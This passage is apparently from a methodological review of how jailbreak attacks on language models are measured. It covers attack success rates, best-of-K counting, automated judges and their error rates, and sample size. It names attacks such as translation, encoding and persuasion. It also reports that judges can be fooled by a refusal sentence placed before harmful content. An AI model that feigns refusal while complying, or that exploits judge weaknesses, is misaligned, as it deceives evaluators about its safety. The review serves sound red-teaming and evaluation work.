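| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 1.2% |

These averages, calculated from the paper's detailed results, change the meaning of its headline finding. The paper reports a VSM of 0.803 for Mistral and says that the best ASR overstates typical performance about fivefold. Most of that difference is between plain-English and encoded requests, because encoding made the attack much less successful on these models.

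It's also unclear whether the 81% reflects a jailbreak. The paper gives no ASR for the plain prompts without the examples. If Mistral would have answered 75% of them anyway, the attack added at most 6 points. If it would have answered only 20%, the examples alone had a large effect. A single run of the 100 plain prompts would have distinguished these cases. The Union Coverage of 100% has the same problem, since the six settings that changed no letters together covered 95% of the prompts.

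The settings might rank in the opposite order on models that can read the encoding, so this doesn't show that encoding attacks are harmless in general.

### Whether a successful prompt works again

A high best-of-K score does not measure how often each successful prompt would work again. If a prompt has a 2% chance of success and works once in 100 tries, its chance on the next try is still 2%. In their May 2026 study, Monteuuis and colleagues describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 attempts, even though the attack had a published ASR of 80%.

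The rule requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row lowered the ASR only when the judge was inconsistent. If the target models had complied on some tries and refused on others, the rule should have lowered the ASR with a deterministic judge too. It didn't in any of the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, which suggests that the judge gave all ten verdicts on the same response or that the models' responses hardly varied. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a prompt would get another harmful answer.

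The strict rule is also very sensitive to noise in the judge. A response that the judge flags 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row. For one multi-turn attack, raising only the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 cut the ASR under this rule from 86% to 32%.

While searching for jailbreak prompts, Monteuuis and colleagues sent each candidate to the target several times with different random seeds and kept it only if every response was judged harmful. Raising the requirement from one response to ten increased the ASR in the strict final test by 12 to 30 points. Some prompts therefore seem more dependable than others, and an attacker can select for the dependable ones. But the judge's inconsistency also affects which prompts are kept, so it's hard to say how much of the gain reflects the models' behaviour.

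The sample size is also uncertain. The discussion of random seeds mentions a set of 10 prompts, where one prompt changes the result by 10 percentage points, but the margins of error in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts. JailbreakBench, the stated source of the prompts, has only 100 harmful behaviours.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested recent closed models only on harmless prompts, sending 20 of them to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. Responses from Haiku 4.5 matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but those from Sonnet 4.6 matched only 58.5% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a test of a commercial model can be repeated exactly, although different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different decision about whether to help.

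How much repeatability matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one answer can keep trying until a prompt works and never use it again. A prompt shared with thousands of people does more damage if it works every time. To measure repeatability, a researcher could send each successful prompt another 20 times, judge every new response once with a deterministic judge, and report the distribution of success rates across prompts.

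### Equal attempts, a resampled baseline and a success curve

All these results support giving competing attacks the same number of tries. The count should include responses used while searching, and the attacks need the same rule for choosing which responses the judge sees. For attacks that search in rounds, researchers also need to report the number and length of the searches, because five responses can come from one long search or five short ones.

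The plain prompts should then get the same number of responses, settings, and judge as the jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak reaches 70% in 50 tries, while the plain prompts reach 5% in one try and 55% in 50. The jailbreak seems to add 65 points when compared with the single try, but it adds only 15 over the matched baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest an even harder baseline in which each try makes a small random change to the prompt.

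Resampling one wording of a prompt may not give an adequate baseline. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, with no attempt to get past the model's refusals, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Including a few neutral paraphrases in the baseline would help show whether a jailbreak has more effect than ordinary rewording.

Reporting the ASR at every budget, as a curve, avoids having to choose one number of tries. It needs no extra data if the researcher has saved all the responses. When $c$ of the $n$ responses to a goal are successes, the chance that a random selection of $K$ of them includes at least one is

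$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

The best-of-K rate is the chance that at least one of K responses picked at random from those collected for a goal is a success, averaged over all goals. For example, a goal with 2 successes in 100 responses contributes 2% at one try and about 19% at ten.

The formula works only up to the number of responses collected. For more attempts than that, a researcher can use the curve from Feng and colleagues. The simpler method they compared it with underestimates the ASR because it assumes that a goal with no successes so far will never have one. In one test with ten tries per goal, the simpler method predicted an ASR of 71% after 50 tries, while the curve predicted 93.1% and the true figure was 93.3%.

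The curve can also estimate how many tries an attacker would need to reach a target rate $\tau$:

$$K_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/a}$$

where $a$ is the curve's exponent. If an attack has reached 80% after 100 tries, getting to 95% would take about 570 tries when $a$ is 0.8 and 3,200 when it is 0.4. (The paper's explanation says that a small exponent means faster growth, but its equation implies the opposite.) In three cases that Feng and colleagues checked, reaching 95% actually took between 223 and 484 tries, and the predictions were off by 4% to 19%.

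For very rare failures, Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper method that requires access to the model's weights. They take responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_j)}{\tilde{p}(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

Here $p(x_j)$ and $\tilde{p}(x_j)$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model would produce response $x_j$, and $h(x_j)$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the original model would almost never give therefore counts for very little. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which would normally take 10 to 20 times as many samples.

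The number of responses needed also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Larsen recommends about ten per prompt when combining results from several temperatures, because ten are usually enough to find the model's most common decision. But ten are far too few to rule out a harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 tries. With that many tries, the judge's occasional mistakes can account for much of the curve, so a person should check at least one flagged response for every goal counted as a success.

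## Checking automated judges against human labels

Jailbreak tests usually produce far more responses than people can read, so researchers rely on automated judges. Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels is the main way to find out how often it is wrong.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. However, it counts gibberish as a success because it finds no refusal phrase, and it counts a complete harmful answer as a failure if one of the phrases appears anywhere in it.

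A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell successful attacks from failed ones. HarmBench uses one as its judge. A classifier takes little compute to run and researchers can keep a fixed copy, but it may do badly on responses unlike those in its training data.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model that reads the request, the response and a written rubric. Researchers can change the rubric without training anything, but the verdicts depend on the model that applies it. Some models also refuse to assess harmful text, which leaves gaps in the data.

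### StrongREJECT and the early overestimates

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a rubric that measures how useful a response would be to an attacker. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

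where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores zero. A response with 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 harmful prompts. The targets were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a version of an open model that its developers had trained to stop refusing. Five people rated each response, and the median of their ratings served as the correct score. This produced 1,361 labelled responses, which the researchers used to compare nine judges, including these six:

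| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge (rubric) | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

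All scores run from 0 to 1, so word matching overstated success by almost half the scale on average. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo agrees with the human ranking. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and word matching's negative value means it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones.

Most of the earlier judges overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Souly and colleagues found one reason for this in the jailbreaks themselves, since those that were best at preventing refusals also tended to make the answers worse. They showed this by sending jailbroken requests to Dolphin, which had little reason to refuse anything, and by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. A judge that only checks for refusal gives these poor answers full credit. For example, an earlier paper reported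 a 43% success rate for a translation attack on GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the responses were mostly vague or incoherent.

The comparison somewhat favours StrongREJECT because its developers designed the rubric to measure the same quality that the human raters were scoring. OpenAI's moderation tool flags harmful text in general and was not designed to measure how well a jailbreak worked. Even so, the size of the errors was strong evidence against word matching in 2024.

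### GuidedBench's case-by-case criteria

A general rubric still leaves the judge to decide what a useful answer to each request would contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) has separate criteria for each of its 200 harmful questions. (Its team is different from the one behind Generation Exploitation.) Questions have an average of 4.3 scoring points, which are specific things or steps that a successful answer must include. The score is the share of these points that the judge finds in the answer.

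Huang and colleagues tested ten jailbreaks on five models, the newest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the jailbreaks had published success rates above 90%, but the best one in these tests averaged only about 29%, on the two Llama models where it could be run. Much of that difference may come from stricter judging, but the two figures also measure different things. A score of 29% could mean complete answers to 29% of the questions, or half of the scoring points on 58% of them. The questions also differed, because the researchers had selected and rewritten theirs so that models would refuse them when asked without a jailbreak.

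The main claim in Huang and colleagues' abstract is that GuidedBench's criteria cut the variance between evaluators by at least 76.03%. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-pro) scored the same responses, and the variance measures how much their scores differed. The variance was 0.0077 with GuidedBench's criteria and 0.0429 with StrongREJECT's overall score, a cut of 82%. The cuts against two other judging systems were also 82% to 83%. The 76.03% comes from a comparison with StrongREJECT's specificity rating alone. The cut is about 73% against its convincingness rating, so "at least" isn't quite right.

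Part of the reduction is arithmetic. If one of three evaluators disagrees with the others, its score differs by 1 on a yes-or-no verdict but by only 0.25 on one of four scoring points, which makes the resulting variance one-sixteenth as large. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three evaluators can make the same mistake.

Better evidence of accuracy comes from responses that failed in recognisable ways. Under HarmBench's criteria, 64% of responses that merely reworded the request counted as successes, compared with 17% under StrongREJECT's and 5% under GuidedBench's. When the model had misunderstood the request, the rates were 39% under StrongREJECT's criteria and 7% under GuidedBench's. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model picked out these failed responses, and a few contained harmful information. But the differences are large enough to suggest that spelling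 out what counts as an answer prevents many false positives.

### What disagreement between judges can't prove

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much judges' results can differ. It tested eight jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests per model, for a total of 150 combinations of request and model per jailbreak. The table shows the share counted as successes by refusal-word matching, by the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, and by a Qwen3 model that applied StrongREJECT's rubric.

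| Jailbreak | Word matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight jailbreaks under word matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric judge. The rubric judge wasn't always the strictest, though, since it gave the other two jailbreaks much higher rates than the classifier did.

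This disagreement alone can't show which judge is wrong. Word matching checks whether the model refused, while the rubric measures whether it gave useful help, so both verdicts can be correct by their own definitions. Two judges can also share a definition and make different mistakes. In this study, the judges also didn't always assess the same responses. Translation produced four responses per request, and word matching counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier scored only one response, which a separate model had selected.

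*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reviewed 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses neither refuse nor help, so 96.0% is clearly a poor estimate of how often the attack produced something useful. The 2.7% estimate could also be wrong, because nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting. The same Qwen3 model also wrote the persuasion prompts, which may have affected the high score it gave that attack.

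Agreement between judges can also mislead. Two judges could both report a rate of 50% while disagreeing about every response, or they could agree on every response and both be wrong.

### What human labels show about newer judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 responses from HarmBench. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. HarmBench's classifier had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%. Three language-model judges had similar or better precision, at 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Using the least sensitive one would give a measured success rate only about one-fifteenth of the true rate.

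The classifier had an advantage because the responses came from its own validation set. However, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that the classifier agreed with human labels better than three other judges did, with and without defences on the target.

Gao also added harmless framing around harmful responses while leaving the harmful text unchanged. This changed 57% to 100% of the language-model judges' verdicts, depending on the judge. Adding just one refusal sentence at the start changed 39% to 88%. A model that says it can't help and then helps anyway could therefore look much safer than it is.

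The worst result for automated judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. The StrongREJECT classifier had flagged every response as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they were right only slightly more often than chance.

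Judges would be more accurate on an ordinary sample, so these results do not show that they are close to useless in general. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which means that StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response in the set. The set also contained almost no plain refusals, which most judges recognise easily.

But the result is relevant to best-of-K scoring, which counts a goal as achieved if even one response is flagged. On Gemma 3 1B, an attack that makes many small random changes to the prompt had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They also found that the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. A majority vote, like the one in the poetry study, can't remove errors that the judges share.

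Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the expected false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed, so it can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, so the same judge will have lower precision on a safer model, where a larger share of the responses are harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

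### From judge errors to the expected rate

A more complete correction uses the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is another name for recall, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of truly harmless responses that it flags. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the responses is truly harmful. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of these. The remaining $1-a$ are harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of them. Adding the two groups gives

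$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

The expected ASR equals the true rate for every value of $a$ only if the judge is perfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel at

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}+(1-\mathrm{TPR})}$$

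Most models respond safely most of the time, so false positives usually matter more than missed harmful responses. If 5% of responses are truly harmful, the judge could wrongly flag 19 harmless responses for every harmful one it could miss.

Knowing a judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both respond harmfully exactly half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The error rates below follow from the figures in their example.

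| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

For system A, the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. The same calculation gives 60% for system B. A reader would see a 14-point difference in safety where there is none, and testing more responses wouldn't remove this error.

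Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judging errors can also depend on the attack. Strings of nonsense text may confuse the target model into giving incoherent responses, which some judges count as successful attacks.

### Error rates that don't fit the MLCommons results

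The judge in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark is a group of language models that work in stages. It checks for a refusal, decodes the response if necessary, then rates it from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a response counts as unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale.

Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 human-labelled responses. It flagged 83.6% of the unsafe responses (TPR) and 37.9% of the safe ones (FPR). They had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, accepting more false alarms in exchange.

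These error rates can't apply to the benchmark itself, because a judge with an FPR of 37.9% would have flagged about 37.9% of the responses even if all of them had been safe. The judge actually flagged only 11.08% of the responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of those under attack. Even for the most successful category of attack, the rate was 35.7%.

Rearranging the formula for the expected ASR gives the standard correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend for language-model judges:

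$$\hat a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

MLCommons doesn't report a corrected rate, but putting its published figures into the formula gives

$$\hat a_{\text{attack}} = \frac{0.1865-0.379}{0.836-0.379} \approx -0.42, \qquad \hat a_{\text{plain}} = \frac{0.1108-0.379}{0.836-0.379} \approx -0.59$$

True rates of −42% and −59% are impossible. Lee and colleagues replace values below zero with zero, but here that would make both rates 0% and suggest that the jailbreaks had no effect. It makes more sense to treat the negative values as a warning that the error rates don't fit the data.

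The results also imply that the judge's real FPR on the benchmark can't have been much above 11% on the plain prompts or 19% under attack, as long as the judge was no more likely to flag a safe response than an unsafe one. Both limits are at most half of the 37.9% measured on the labelled set, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Several differences between the labelled set and the benchmark could explain this. The labelled responses came from 15 base prompts, ten attacks and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 base prompts, eleven attacks and eight models. The labelled set included no responses to two of the benchmark's attacks, because MLCommons added those attacks later. It also seems to have contained only responses to jailbreaks, in which case it can't be used to measure errors on plain prompts.

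The mix of safe responses probably matters most. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of plain refusals and 50% of ambiguous but safe responses. If three-quarters of the safe responses in the labelled set are ambiguous, the FPR is 38%. If only a quarter of those in the benchmark are ambiguous, the FPR falls to 14%, although the judge hasn't changed. The large models in version 1.0 may have refused more clearly than the models in the labelled set.

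To find the true unsafe rate, MLCommons would need to have people label a random sample of the benchmark's own responses, drawn separately for plain and jailbroken prompts. The sample would have to include responses that the judge marked safe as well as those it flagged. Until then, the true unsafe rate is unknown, and the 18.65% is only the share of responses that the judge flagged. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating the absolute rates as precise estimates.

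### When judge errors shrink an increase and when they create one

If the judge has the same error rates on plain and jailbroken prompts, false positives partly cancel when we subtract one rate from the other. With $a_0$ as the true rate on plain prompts and $a_1$ as the true rate under attack, the expected difference is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_1-\mathrm{ASR}_0 = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(a_1-a_0)$$

The factor TPR − FPR is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so the measured increase is smaller than the true one. Errors of this kind can hide a real increase, but they can't make one appear when the true rate hasn't changed. With MLCommons' published error rates, the factor is 0.457, so a true increase of 20 percentage points would appear as about 9.

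Errors that change when the jailbreak is applied are more dangerous. If TPR and FPR change by $\Delta\mathrm{TPR}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{FPR}$ under attack, the expected difference becomes

$$(\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{FPR}_0)(a_1-a_0)+\Delta\mathrm{TPR}\times a_1+\Delta\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a_1)$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_0$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ are the rates on plain prompts. The last two terms don't depend on whether the jailbreak made the model any less safe. When harmful responses are rare, $1-a_1$ is close to 1, so nearly all of a rise in the FPR shows up as a rise in the ASR.

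For example, suppose that 5% of responses are truly harmful both with and without the jailbreak, and that the judge's TPR is always 85%. If its FPR is 5% on responses to plain prompts and 15% on the stranger responses that the jailbreak produces, the measured ASR roughly doubles, from 9.0% to 18.5%, even though the true rate of harmful responses has not changed.

Encoded responses can instead make a judge understate a jailbreak's effect. Suppose a jailbreak raises the true ASR from 5% to 20%, but the judge can't decode most of the encoded answers, so its TPR falls from 85% to 30%. If the FPR stays at 5%, the measured ASR rises only from 9.0% to 10.0%, an increase of 1 point instead of 15.

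The next table applies this reasoning to the overall result of version 1.0. It assumes a TPR of 83.6% throughout and shows four invented pairs of false positive rates, all low enough to be consistent with the published results.

| FPR, plain | FPR, attacked | Corrected rate, plain | Corrected rate, attacked | Corrected increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.5% | 17.4% | 15.9 |
| 5% | 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 |
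| 5% | 12% | 7.7% | 9.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 15% | 7.7% | 5.3% | −2.4 |

The published increase of 7.57 points is therefore compatible with a true increase twice as large, or with none. The last two rows are more plausible than they may look, because Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain prompts. The calculation applies only to the average over all models and attacks. Explaining away the increase of about 21 points for the three smaller models would require a much bigger change in the judge's errors.

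A correction therefore needs separate error rates for each condition and preferably for each model. Lee and colleagues show that one set of human labels can be reused for other data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is truly correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where that assumption fails, using Gemma 4 31B to judge two models' answers to biology questions. The factor TPR − FPR was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In these tests, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

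These were exam answers, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreak responses. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is small for a weak judge, so any mistake in the error rates is magnified. In one of Fiedler's simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction produced rates further from the truth than the raw rates.

### How well people agree

These corrections treat human labels as the truth, although people also disagree. In the MLCommons study, nine people independently labelled an initial 40 responses. The reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.54 for their ratings of whether a response treated the harm as acceptable and 0.63 for their ratings of how much it helped. The final verdict can be more consistent than the two ratings because a disagreement between 0 and 1 on either scale doesn't affect it.

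One person then labelled the remaining 819 responses. If that person was unusually lenient about borderline cases, some of the judge's correct flags would be counted as false positives, and the reported FPR of 37.9% would be too high. Maple and colleagues plan to have more people review the labels for version 1.1.

Other studies also report high agreement. In *GuidedBench*, two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 cases, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert 97.1% of the time and with the other 94.9%. *Coin Flip* reviewed 90 assignments from hired labellers and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Simple percentages like these can be high partly because one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of cases are clear failures, two people who label everything a failure will always agree.

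Different studies can use different standards, even when there is agreement within each study. StrongREJECT gives a low score to a vague or unconvincing answer, while the *Coin Flip* labellers could count a technically useless answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply. A judge that closely matches one group of labellers may therefore do badly against the other, and its error rates apply only to the definition that the labellers used.

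### How far relative scoring helps

MLCommons tries to reduce the effect of judge errors by dividing each model's unsafe rate by a reference model's rate. The grade is "Very Good" for a ratio of 0.5 or less, "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" from 1.5 up to 3, and "Poor" at 3 or more.

This works well if the judge's only error is to miss the same share of harmful responses for every model, because the ratio then stays the same. False positives don't cancel out. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 20% and the reference model's is 5%, a ratio of 4, which should mean a grade of "Poor". A judge with a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 10% would report rates of about 24.7% and 13.7%. The ratio falls to 1.8, so the model is graded "Fair".

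If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the differences between models will shrink but their order will still be right. The order can also be wrong when error rates differ between models, as in the example of two equally safe systems with rates of 46% and 60%. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grading, but they acknowledge that its errors may vary between models and attacks.

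The top grade, "Excellent", has a different problem because it sets an absolute limit of 0.1% on a model's unsafe rate. A perfectly safe model would normally miss that grade if the judge wrongly flagged even 1% of its responses.

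## Sampling error, sample size and statistical tests

A measured success rate would be uncertain even with a perfect judge, because every test covers only a sample of the requests an attacker might make. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that most samples are too small for reliable comparisons of attacks, defences or models. Common jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use only part of one. The paper cites studies that tested 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts.

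The argument treats each prompt as a coin toss that comes up "success" with an unknown probability $p$. If a tester draws $n$ prompts independently, the measured rate has a standard deviation (its typical distance from $p$) of

$$\mathrm{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the measured rate is 50% and its standard deviation is 4.08 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many prompts. The real uncertainty is larger, because models answer with some randomness and real users' requests differ from a benchmark's.

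Beyer and colleagues apply this to a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring a published chart. On 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. On 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, the counts were 232 and 222, with a p-value of about 0.12. The public data therefore supported only the claim about harmful requests, although Guan and colleagues also had larger internal datasets that supported the claim about harmless ones.

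Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a practical reason for using small datasets. The appended-string attack from the AdvBench paper needs about 256,000 passes through the model for a single prompt, so a university may be unable to afford a test ten times larger. A small test can also be enough when the effect is very large.

### Intervals for low rates

The textbook 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, 3 of 192 responses (1.56%) to plain prompts about violent crime were unsafe. The textbook interval for this rate runs from −0.2% to 3.3%, although a negative rate is impossible.

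Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, use the Wilson interval for this reason. For $x$ unsafe responses out of $n$, and with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For 3 of 192, the centre is 2.5% and the half-width is 2.0 points, so the interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.5%. This uncertainty greatly affects ratios. Under attack, the unsafe rate for violent crime was 16.67%, about 11 times the observed baseline. The ratio would be under 4 if the true baseline were 4.5%, and over 30 if it were 0.5%.

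The Wilson interval also gives a usable upper limit when a test produces no failures. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 single-turn attacks when no defence was in place. The upper limit for 0 failures in 100 is 3.7%, so each model could still comply with about one such attack in 27. A tester would need about 3,800 responses with no failures to lower the limit to 0.1%, the threshold for MLCommons' top grade.

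### When responses share a prompt

The interval of 0.5% to 4.5% assumes 192 independent responses. In fact, MLCommons sent the same 24 prompts to eight models. A prompt that gets past one model is more likely than average to get past another, so the eight responses to one prompt partly repeat the same information. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

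where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

If the three unsafe responses came from three different prompts, the correlation would be about zero and the original interval would be reasonable. If all three came from the same prompt, the correlation would be about 0.29 and the effective sample size would be 64. The interval would then run from 0.3% to 8.3%. MLCommons hasn't published the breakdown, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

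Even the wider interval applies only to these eight models and to prompts chosen in the same way. Maple and colleagues note that their prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. The 24-prompt baseline, which they describe as the smallest sample in the benchmark and the easiest to enlarge, is one reason they withhold results for each model on each hazard. A model with no unsafe responses to 24 prompts could have a true unsafe response rate as high as 14%.

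Pratap and colleagues don't allow for this problem in one of their intervals. They ran a defence at three settings on the same 100 prompts and six models, and reported that it missed 91 of 283 cases, or 32%, with an interval of 27% to 38%. Many of those cases are the same prompt and model counted up to three times. If each set of three carried no more information than a single case, the interval would be about 24% to 42%.

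Near-copies within a dataset have the same effect. Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates from AdvBench's 520 requests and were left with 207. If near-copies always received the same verdict, an interval based on 520 requests would need to be at least 1.6 times as wide.

Resampling by prompt, a form of the bootstrap, handles these cases without an estimate of the correlation. The researcher draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Each time a prompt is drawn, the researcher includes all its responses, from every model and every attempt. The researcher then recalculates the rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the dataset has near-copies, the researcher should draw each group of near-copies as a whole. The method is unreliable with only a few dozen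 prompts, and it fails completely when a test finds no failures, because every resample then gives a rate of zero.

### How small a difference a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. To compare two groups of prompts with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of prompts needed in each group is approximately

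$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, which combines the 5% significance level with 80% power. Near a rate of 50%, where results vary most, the formula gives these limits:

| Prompts per group | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 264 | 12 points |
| 520 | 9 points |
| 1,200 | 6 points |

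A study with 100 prompts per group that finds no significant difference can't rule out a true difference of 10 points. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the significant differences they find. With 100 prompts per group and rates near 50%, the measured difference has to be about 14 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, any significant result will either overstate it at least almost threefold or point in the wrong direction.

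The number of prompts needed also depends on the starting rate:

| Change in the true rate | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 6% | 210 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |

A rise of 5 percentage points is easier to detect when the baseline is low, because results vary less. But the changes that matter in a well-defended model may be much smaller than that. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 prompts per group, more than four times the number in AdvBench.

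### Testing the same prompts twice

These figures are for two separate groups of prompts. When a tester sends the same prompts in both conditions, McNemar's test makes better use of the data. It is based only on the prompts whose outcome differed between the conditions.

Take the earlier hypothetical test of 100 prompts, in which the unsafe rate rises from 8% to 20%. The individual results might look like this:

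| | Unsafe with the jailbreak | Safe with the jailbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in plain form | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in plain form | 15 | 77 | 92 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The outcome changed for 18 prompts, with 15 going from safe to unsafe and 3 from unsafe to safe. If the jailbreak had no effect on the overall rate, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would be about 0.008. An unpaired test comparing 8% with 20% gives about 0.014. The 95% interval for the 12-point rise is about 4 to 20 points with pairing and 2.5 to 21.5 without it.

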